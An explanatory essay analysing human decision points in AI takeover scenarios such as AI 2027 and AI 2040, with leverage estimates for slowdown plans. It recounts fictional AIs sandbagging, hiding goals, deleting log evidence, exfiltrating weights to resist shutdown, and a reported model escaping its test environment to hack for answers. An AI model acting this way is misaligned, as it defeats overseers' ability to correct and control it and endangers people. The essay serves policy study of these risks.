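# Pivotal human decisions in AI takeover scenarios

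## What is a branch point in an AI takeover scenario?

A branch point in an AI takeover scenario is a place where the story divides according to what people choose. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Nobody has seen one, so researchers who want to think about it in detail often write scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how events could run. In some scenarios, there is a single version of events until a group of people makes a decision, and the writer then follows each option to its own ending.

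A widely read example, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose newest AI shows signs in autumn 2027 of working against the company. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to carry on. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer design, and humans remain in control.

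### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario writer has to pick one outcome, even when a forecast spreads probability over many. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, forecasts the time between AI that fully automates coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. His median is two years, and his 80th percentile is about ten. In the scenario, this step takes about a year.

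Each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they wrote for their AI, but the story needed some goals. A writer who picks the most likely event at every step can still leave out events that will probably happen eventually. Lifland's example is an upheaval with a 3% chance each month, which has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years.

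AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, concedes in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that the story form hides which parts its writers feel sure of, since it is awkward to write "with 38% probability" into a plot. The year in the title of *AI 2027* also misled people. A note on the scenario's website explains that 2027 was the writers' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

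One vivid story can also dominate a reader's thinking. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring, the habit of tying later estimates to a first one, is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. The usual remedy is to write several, and a story with two endings is a small step in that direction. GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote five for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* so that officials can test policies against them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios alongside numerical forecasts.

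### Misalignment and the research loop

The danger in takeover stories usually begins with misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals or habits differ from what its developers intended. Developers can't write goals directly into a modern AI, so they train it by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour and then judge the result from outside. At OpenBrain, most of the training rewards success at hard tasks and a small part rewards honesty. Except for a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest.

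The fictional models become gradually less aligned. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 produces whatever looks good to its overseers but does not plot against them. Agent-4, the model at issue in the vote, has its own goals and hides them. A co-author told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the difference in goals becomes truly apparent only after people have put the AIs in charge of everything.

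Agent-4 is a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at its time. The public can't use it, but OpenBrain runs it for its own research. This is internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it too. Keeping a dangerous model off the market therefore does not remove the danger. When the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company, OpenBrain declines to release it but keeps using it internally. Apart from Chinese spies, only the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, and a few dozen officials know Agent-2's full abilities.

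Models get better through more compute and better algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them to train, and OpenBrain builds datacentres that could train a model with 10²⁸, about 500 times as many. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current progress to them.

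AI can help find better algorithms, which lead to better AI, which speeds up research further. AI 2027 measures this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 with Agent-3 in March 2027, and 50 with Agent-4.

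This is why scenario authors think people will have little time to choose. At a multiplier of 50, a week of work equals nearly a year of unaided research. If a committee deliberates for a month while Agent-4 keeps working, Agent-4 will do about four years' worth of research. Such speeds can't last, because research runs into diminishing returns. In the authors' example, a field with five to ten years of progress left would use it up in 18 to 37 days at a multiplier of 100. But a few weeks could be enough to produce a successor that nobody can check. Stopping also has a downside, because a rival needs only two months to reach OpenBrain's present level.

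Part of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research now exists outside fiction. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a dramatic acceleration driven by this loop as one of several plausible paths to 2030. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, a leading developer, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is an independent evaluator and had access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so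 outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

METR's doubling and the story's multiplier measure different things. METR compared a company with its own recent past, when its researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the multiplier compares research with AI to research without it. Even so, the story's multiplier of 50 is far larger than a doubling. The loop is real, but it is still only a prediction that it will compress years of progress into weeks. Lifland's ten-year tail allows for a much slower course, in which people would have more chances to make decisions.

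### Three conditions

A turning point in a scenario is a branch point only if it meets three conditions: someone can choose, the options are open at that time, and they lead to different outcomes. The vote on Agent-4, as AI 2027 describes it, meets all three. The committee has authority over the model, OpenBrain can still switch it off, and the two possible decisions lead to opposite endings.

The difficulty of alignment fails the first condition. Researchers may discover how hard it is, and can put more or less effort into finding out, but nobody can choose the answer. Some scenario writers build their stories mainly on facts of this kind. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European research group, started with nine yes-or-no statements about the world. One was whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even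 when the systems are too capable for humans to judge their work. Another was whether AI could speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations, the Centre discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it later reworked into five scenarios. It deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities.

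Several of those storylines share an opening until a distinctive event separates them. That event resembles a branch point, but it may be an accident or a technical surprise rather than a human decision. Some statements do depend on human decisions, such as whether at least twenty countries and regions reach a binding agreement, but the method treats these only as true or false and doesn't name who decides. A reader can use the set of storylines to ask whether a policy would work across different worlds, though it is less useful for finding out whose decision would have led to one world instead of another.

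The second condition rules out choices that come too late. In the race ending, Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the takeover in 2030. Between those dates, people may still have the formal right to approve what the AIs do but little power to refuse, so a vote in 2029 would not give them a real choice.

Options can also be missing because nobody prepared them. While writing a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop it. People's options at a branch point depend on what others did years before, often without thinking of it as a decision about AI takeover.

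The deal between the United States and China is a useful case for the third condition. In both endings, the two countries agree to run a jointly designed AI. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned and people benefit from the deal. In the race ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned, and the treaty merges two sets of non-human goals. The diplomats make much the same choice each time. The results differ because earlier decisions and some luck have already determined whether the AIs they negotiate with are aligned.

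The effect of the vote also depends on facts nobody chose. A three-month slowdown can save the situation if alignment takes three months of careful work, but it helps very little if alignment takes ten years. A choice's leverage is how much it changes the probability of the outcome, and a story with one path per option isn't enough to estimate it.

### How the authors wrote the two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their introduction that they began in the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then kept asking themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, many times. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and this process produced the race ending. Lifland wrote most of the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The work also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises,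 in which people play the companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 readers.

The AI 2027 team wrote the second branch after finishing the first, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. In an appendix headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they explain that they changed their procedure for this branch. They kept the same branch point, with its misalignment and concentration of power, and wrote what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control. They do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, but they think slowing down is the better choice at the branch point. In a second appendix, they add that the hopeful branch rests on optimistic technical assumptions and needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

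AI 2027 reached its race ending by reasoning forwards from a situation to its consequences. For the slowdown ending, it fixed the outcome first and looked for the likeliest path to it. The difference between the two endings therefore includes any good luck that path required, as well as the effect of the vote. A fairer test would start from a vote to slow down, ask what happens next, and accept whatever ending results, including the bad ones. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown branch than it should, and added that the people in it could not be very confident that things would go well.

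*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, is more critical, finding "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown branch and calling the race the only realistic path of the two. That is one reviewer's judgement, and AI 2027's own failed drafts are probably better evidence. Before settling on the published branch, the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic, because the politics between countries would not support a long delay.

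AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has a different purpose. The team announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The decisions in the scenario show what the team wants people to do, so they are weak evidence about what people will do.

### Pause, rollback and disclosure

Three choices recur in these scenarios, and all three appear within a few pages of *AI 2027*. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team asks the leadership to suspend Agent-4 until they can run further tests. This is a pause, which means temporarily stopping the training or use of one model or of all frontier models. It differs from a slowdown in the strict sense, in which development continues at a deliberately lower speed. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent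 is close behind. The chief executive later proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed, so the committee has more than two options.

The safety team also wants to bring back Agent-3 to help design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. Withdrawing a model and returning to an earlier one is called a rollback. A rollback often accompanies a pause, but it also requires that the older model still be available and that the company be willing to work with a weaker tool.

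Then someone gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. This is disclosure, which means making information about a model or an incident known outside the company, with or without the company's consent. The person disclosing it doesn't need authority over the model, only access to the facts and a willingness to take the risk. In the story, the leak draws in the public, Congress and foreign governments, and the White House sets up the committee that will vote. The leak happens before the story splits into its two endings, so neither shows what would have happened if the memo had stayed secret.

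## Which decisions do the scenarios treat as decisive?

### The vote on Agent-4

When the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027, its members have evidence that the model is misaligned but no proof. The evidence dates from September, when Agent-3, an older model that helps oversee Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse. The improvement would make sense if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing the work subtly badly and the noise disrupted that effort. Kokotajlo and colleagues link the test to real research on detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

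The other evidence comes from interpretability probes, tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. They show that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover quite a lot. Some of this is innocent, because its alignment research requires it, but Agent-4 also thinks about these topics during unrelated work. Any one of these anomalies could be the kind of oddity AI researchers see all the time, so the safety team bases its memo on the pattern they form together.

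A real committee might not get even this much. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, since Agent-4 is already better than people at the relevant work. The committee would then never receive a memo or hold a vote.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the project is making years of progress in weeks while depending entirely on a model that may be working against it, and that if OpenBrain keeps trusting the model, there is a serious chance of AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They say America could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options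 extreme and unlikely.

The two sides mostly don't answer each other's arguments. One describes how bad the outcome could be if Agent-4 is misaligned, and the other describes the harm a delay would do if it isn't. Nobody in the story gives a probability of misalignment or says how high it would have to be before the company should stop.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are present before the story splits, so they are also present when the committee votes to continue. The split reflects real uncertainty about how a divided committee would vote, but it doesn't explain what would tip the vote, which is what someone hoping to influence it would most want to know.

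The two options are also more alike than their endings suggest. In practice, the committee chooses whether OpenBrain will suppress the warning signs or investigate them. If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain changes the model's written rules and retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the copies' private communication channel and questions them until it has enough evidence to shut the model down.

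### Choices that pass without a vote

By October, earlier choices have limited what the committee can know and do. Most of those choices get only a sentence or two in the story.

In March 2027, OpenBrain adopts what Kokotajlo and colleagues call neuralese, which lets a model pass much richer information from one step of its thinking to the next, but in a form that people can't read. Until then, its models have written out their intermediate reasoning as text that staff can read. By September, even Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's version of neuralese. The story introduces neuralese as a technical breakthrough, and nobody argues about adopting it, but OpenBrain has to reverse the decision in the slowdown ending, where Agent-4's replacement goes back to reasoning in English. The replacement speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but its overseers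 can see what it is planning. If OpenBrain had kept readable reasoning in March, the committee might have had far better evidence in October.

In May, under new security rules, OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. That presumably leaves fewer people on the project to argue for caution in the autumn, although the story doesn't make the connection.

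In August, American officials consider what an AI arms control treaty with China might look like, and whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. But they would rather extend America's lead. China has good reason to want a treaty because it is behind and afraid of losing, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". By October, opponents of a slowdown can dismiss a treaty as a last-minute idea. It would have been a more serious option if talks had begun in August.

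By September, Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity, monitoring the network for intruders and searching it for weak points. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "a natural choice" because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and Chinese infiltration is a severe threat. But Agent-4 is also under suspicion, and it is now guarding the same network that contains it.

The last of these choices comes in November, and only in the race ending. DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' case that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue that America should not stop when it is winning, and the President agrees.

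This refusal is plausibly a branch point. The President could accept the offer, and people could probably still switch the AIs off, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say as much about December. But the position is worse than in October, because OpenBrain has by then deployed Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 is already arranging the evidence that the committee sees. To change the outcome, a treaty would have had to lead to a real investigation of the American models as well as a halt to new ones.

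The story forks only at the vote partly because each two-way fork doubles the number of endings to write. If the March, August and September choices were forks too, there would be sixteen endings, before counting November. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Sixteen endings at that level would be too many to write. Forking late also saves work, because both endings share everything up to October.

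The writing method probably matters more. Someone who keeps asking what would happen next will write down the most likely answer. If a company under pressure would almost certainly adopt a faster method of reasoning, the writer sees no reason to fork the story there. An evenly split committee is a more natural place for a fork, because either result is believable. This explanation fits what Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, though they don't give it as their rule for placing the fork.

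The fork may mark the choice that could most easily have gone the other way, which isn't necessarily the choice with the largest effect. A company might be very unlikely to keep its models' reasoning readable, but doing so might still do more good than a narrow vote seven months later. The early choices also come without an alarm. In March, the company has a method that makes its models better, but there is no memo or newspaper story.

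### A shutdown order that comes too late

The choice of Agent-4 as a guard becomes central in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the same story. The two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so the two main changes don't account for all of the difference in outcome.

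Elaris, one of the companies, at first makes the March choice differently. It experiments with neuralese, finds that the model's cheating becomes harder to catch, and stays with readable reasoning because it values its reputation for reliability. By August it can no longer accept the loss of speed and adopts neuralese after all, with the help of NeuroMorph's methods for inspecting a model's internals. Its new model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned. It is unclear how much the delay helped. The variant's author says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

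People are also more alarmed before the crisis starts. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive care patients die of overdoses. The logs show that the model had identified the risk but not reported it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires companies to submit frontier models for national security testing.

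Meanwhile, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and prepares for it. Chinese hackers often try to steal American models, and Agent-4 uses its large role in cybersecurity to let the next attempt succeed and hide the evidence. Without anyone at OpenBrain knowing, a full copy of Agent-4 is in China by early October, where it forms an alliance with DeepCent's own misaligned model, Deep-1.

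The safety team's memo leaks on 10 October, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment under Department of Energy supervision. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human scientists find the results ambiguous.

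Their report does establish that if either model is hostile, it could probably protect its goals from any further alignment training. That undermines the chief executive's compromise in AI 2027, which relies on more safety training. To have a hope of getting an aligned model, developers would have to train a new one by different methods.

The President then faces the same dilemma as the committee in AI 2027, with China close behind and no proof that the AI is misaligned. Unlike the committee, the White House states a threshold, deciding that it can't allow an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" to keep running. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

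Freezing Agent-4 is what the worried researchers in AI 2027 wanted, but it doesn't get rid of the model. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but before it does, Agent-4 sends its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes the weights online. It tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and more than a dozen of them begin to use it.

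The order therefore comes too late to be a branch point, because a branch point's options must still be open. The memo circulates at the end of September, the theft takes place in early October, and the order comes in late October. Putting people or another model in charge of security could have changed the result, and suspending Agent-4 on the day of the memo might have too. AI Futures Project follows neither possibility. The order does deprive Agent-4 of the largest computers it had, but by then the President is limiting the damage from earlier decisions.

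Two later choices look more consequential. In November the President decides to pool the country's AI effort in one company, and picks Elaris over OpenBrain because Agent-3, OpenBrain's fallback, may be misaligned too. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. America chooses to destroy much of Iran's drone infrastructure and go no further. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Seeing America's restraint, they decide to bargain instead. Humans keep the Earth, but the two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

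In a comment published with the variant, Kokotajlo says that America might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. That makes December a better candidate for a branch point than the shutdown order. But American leaders were tempted to ignore the threats, and Elara-3 talked them out of it. By this stage an AI's advice shapes the most important human decision in the story, and the outcome depends on whether that AI happens to be aligned.

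Kokotajlo also concedes that AI 2027's slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". This weakens the case for treating the vote to slow down as decisive, since the vote leads to a good ending only if Agent-4 has no copy elsewhere and no means of resisting. The decision to let Agent-4 run the company's security makes both conditions less likely.

### The 2029 fork in *AI 2040*

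The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* moves the main decision to before AI can do AI research by itself. Kokotajlo describes the plot in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In 2027 and 2028, life is much as it is now. AI agents still need people to manage them, and companies haven't fully automated even coding. But the companies keep growing, workers begin to feel the effects, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election. In 2029, the President has five options, which the team sets out in a flowchart.

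The D in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". American companies race each other to automate AI research, and the government puts AIs to work in the military because it fears that China will do the same. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the government adds rules and safeguards but keeps them mild enough for America to stay ahead. These measures can delay progress by a few months at most. Under Plan B, the government does the same and also attacks the Chinese programme, for example by sabotage, so that America can delay longer and still stay ahead.

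The other two plans replace the race with an agreement. Plan S shuts down frontier development, and Kokotajlo expects much of the public to call for this. The team recommends Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's central proposal, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Each country could check what the other's datacentres are doing, and the two would then let AI advance gradually over about a decade.

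Kokotajlo explains that under three of the five plans, B, C and D, a president could try to negotiate first and fall back on the plan if the talks fail. In the short scenarios the team wrote for these three plans, the talks fail each time because America won't let China verify that America is keeping its side of the deal, and China won't accept a deal it can't check. The choice among the five plans therefore depends largely on whether the President will allow foreign inspection of American AI. A president who sincerely wants a slowdown but refuses inspection could still end up in a race.

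*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted summary by a business consultant, gives more of these plots. In Plan C, the leading company grudgingly pauses and its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the President that they can devote a fifth of their compute to safety and still outpace China, and research resumes. In Plan B, the President must choose by 2031 between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war. According to Hamamoto, the team doesn't write out what happens after Plans C and D, but refers readers to AI 2027, where Plan C leads to the slowdown ending and Plan D to the race ending.

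If that summary is right, the 6–4 vote now looks much less important. Both of its endings follow from plans that the team advises against, and the better outcomes depend on a decision a president makes before any committee has to judge Agent-4. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar complaint about the older story in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), comparing its slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, and finding little in it that anyone could use as a plan.

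The decision in favour of Plan A is a premise of the story. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. The team therefore concentrated on how China would respond. In the story, Chinese leaders share some of America's worries about social disruption and loss of control, and they are losing the race, so a deal that forces a tie would suit them.

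That argument is sensible, but it gets weaker if China catches up before 2029, because China would then have less to gain from agreeing to a tie. Some of the critics Mowshowitz cites doubt that any terms would satisfy both governments, since they expect America to insist on a lead that China won't accept. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure became great enough. If the critics are right, a president who chose Plan A in 2029 could still fail to reach an agreement with China.

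Plan A also requires a series of decisions. The deal has to last from 2029 to 2040, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and any new president could abandon it. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Mowshowitz, the team prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because it expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable. In the mid-2030s the governments must also agree to pause development when AI matches top human experts, and later judge when it is safe to continue.

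Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The President could then take the first step without foreign consent, while talks were still going on.

### Scenario sets without a named decider

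The Centre for Future Generations distinguishes its five scenarios by whether automated research advances AI quickly or progress levels off, and by whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. The Centre worked on the set from August 2024 to April 2025. The collected narratives are meant to identify the main decision points for policymakers, with attention to international coordination and concentrated control.

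As with the Centre's yes-or-no statements, no particular person or body decides either variable. Even the industry's concentration results from many investments, mergers and export rules, not a single decision. The paired endings are closer to the fork in AI 2027, because they show that the same speed and concentration of power can lead to different results. Policymakers can learn from them that the outcome can still be influenced, even in the fast scenarios.

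The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* has little plot and leaves the decisions to the officials who read it. The Government Office for Science created five pictures of the world in 2030 by varying how capable AI is, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. In one, highly capable but unpredictable AI is openly available. In another, AI has disappointed almost everyone.

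Some stories, such as Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, follow a single path, so readers have to work out for themselves where someone could have acted differently.

In the scenarios that name a decision-maker, those with better evidence have less time to act on it. The President in *AI 2040* has about a year and acts on general alarm about where AI is heading. The committee in *AI 2027* has specific warning signs about a specific model, but a rival is only two months behind. The President in the competing-AIs variant gets the most thorough test results, but they arrive after the model has escaped.

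| Scenario | Decider | Choice | Evidence in hand | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, October 2027 | Committee of company leaders and officials, ten votes | Keep using Agent-4, or slow down and investigate | Signs of sabotage and of thoughts about takeover, none conclusive | Weeks, with DeepCent two months behind |
| AI 2027, November 2027 (race ending only) | US President | Accept or refuse China's offer of a pause treaty | China's alarm about misalignment, while OpenBrain's own warning signs have gone | About a month before humans lose any plausible chance of control |
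| Competing-AIs variant, late October 2027 | US President | Shut down Agent-4 or let it run | A week of tests, with misalignment "more likely than not" | Too late, because a copy reached China weeks earlier |
| *AI 2040*, 2029 | US President, with China's consent for a slowdown or shutdown deal | Verified slowdown, sabotage of China, spending the lead on safety, racing, or shutdown | Fast progress, public alarm and effects on jobs | About a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive |
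| Centre for Future Generations set | Varies by scenario | Two endings for each of five scenarios | Varies by scenario | Shorter in the fast scenarios than in the gradual ones |
| GO-Science set | The officials who use it | Which policies to adopt, given five possible worlds | Descriptions of each world in 2030 | The years before 2030 |

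## How much can one decision change the outcome?

### Leverage as a product

The President in *AI 2040* has more time than the committee in *AI 2027*, and better options. That doesn't settle which decision matters more to someone trying to prevent a takeover. The leverage of trying to influence a choice depends on three quantities:

leverage = (chance of reaching the branch point with the cautious option still open) × (increase in the chance that the decider takes that option) × (difference in takeover risk between the options)

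Suppose people reach the branch point in time with probability p, and the decider then takes the cautious option with probability q. Takeover risk is r₁ if the decider takes that option and r₂ otherwise, so the risk at the branch point is q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂. Raising q by d lowers that risk by d × (r₂ − r₁). Since people get there in time only with probability p, the overall risk falls by p × d × (r₂ − r₁). These three factors multiply, so if any of them is zero, the overall risk doesn't change.

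The 6–4 vote on Agent-4 looks easy to influence, but it would barely change the outcome if a copy of Agent-4 has already escaped. In March, OpenBrain could still change the outcome by keeping its AI's reasoning readable instead of switching to unreadable reasoning, but an outsider would struggle to get the company to do so.

### Lifland's estimates

In *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, Lifland estimates each plan's chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto lists the figures, which are Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out each plan. The table also includes the authors' odds that each plan will happen. Its last column shows how much the chance of avoiding takeover increases if a president becomes ten percentage points more likely to choose the plan over racing, assuming a 50% chance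 of reaching the choice in time.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens | Gain over racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% | 2.35 points |
| B, sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% | 1.25 points |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% | 1.00 point |
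| C, spending the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% | 0.75 points |
| D, racing | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% | – |

For the verified slowdown, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.1 × (72 − 25) = 2.35 percentage points, or about a one in 43 chance of determining whether a takeover happens. Plan C+ is a variant of Plan C in which the government, as well as the leading company, slows development. Plan S, the complete shutdown, has no estimate, so its leverage can't be compared with the others.

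The 50% chance of reaching the choice in time is illustrative, but it roughly matches Kokotajlo's forecast. He told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The President in *AI 2040* chooses in 2029, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that the choice comes after automation. Some options might still be open then, but they would be worse. Kokotajlo wants America to regulate its own companies before it has a deal with China, partly because a breakthrough could come before the negotiations finish.

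The ten-point shift is more generous. In July 2026, attention turned to an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. The host of Lawfare's podcast reported in August that Kokotajlo had then raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. These are overall probabilities, so they already allow for the possibility that the choice comes too late. A ten-point shift with a 50% chance of reaching the choice is worth five points on the same scale. The example therefore assumes that one person or campaign would raise the probability of Plan A by more than the three points Kokotajlo attributes to the hack.

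The hack may still have had a considerable effect on takeover risk. By Lifland's estimates, moving three percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces the risk by 1.4 percentage points. If the other seven points that Plan D lost went to Plan C, the risk falls by another 1.05 points.

Making Plan A more likely reduces risk about three times as much as making Plan C more likely by the same amount, but the same effort may not produce the same shift. A campaign that could make Plan C ten points more likely would reduce risk equally by making Plan A 3.2 points more likely. The reduction also depends on which plan loses support. If the new supporters of Plan A would otherwise have chosen Plan C, the difference in risk is 32 points instead of 47, and the leverage drops to 1.6 points.

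Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover and a 42% chance of leading to a good future. Much of the gap presumably comes from the other dangers on the team's list, such as a few people using obedient AIs to seize power. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that work on such problems helps only if humans avoid takeover. Preventing a dictatorship is therefore useful in 72% of the worlds that try Plan A and 25% of those that race, which makes the same improvement nearly three times as valuable under Plan A.

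### How far the estimates differ

The earlier *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives an even wider range of takeover risk, from 7% under the most cautious of five plans to 75% under the least cautious. Greenblatt orders the plans by how much political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company with little interest in it, and under Plan E almost nobody works on safety. With the same 50% chance and ten-point shift, moving from Plan E to Plan A would lower takeover risk by 3.4 points.

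Even so, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This is consistent with the large benefit he expects from Plan A, because a safety researcher may have a real chance of changing what their own company does and almost none of bringing about a treaty between the United States and China.

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. According to Hamamoto, the six authors' individual estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, well above the 7% Greenblatt gave a year earlier. He may have become more pessimistic, or his earlier estimate may have assumed a better-run plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A was roughly 15%. Estimates commonly differ this much for an event that has never happened.

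Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree much more about racing than about Plan A. Kokotajlo gives racing a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, and Greenblatt gives it 55%. Both put Plan A somewhere between 70% and 81%, so moving from racing to Plan A must gain 60 to 71 points by Kokotajlo's estimates and 15 to 26 by Greenblatt's. In the worked example, the leverage is then 3.0 to 3.6 points using Kokotajlo's estimates and 0.8 to 1.3 using Greenblatt's. They could agree completely about how to influence a president and still disagree by a factor of two or more about how much good it would do.

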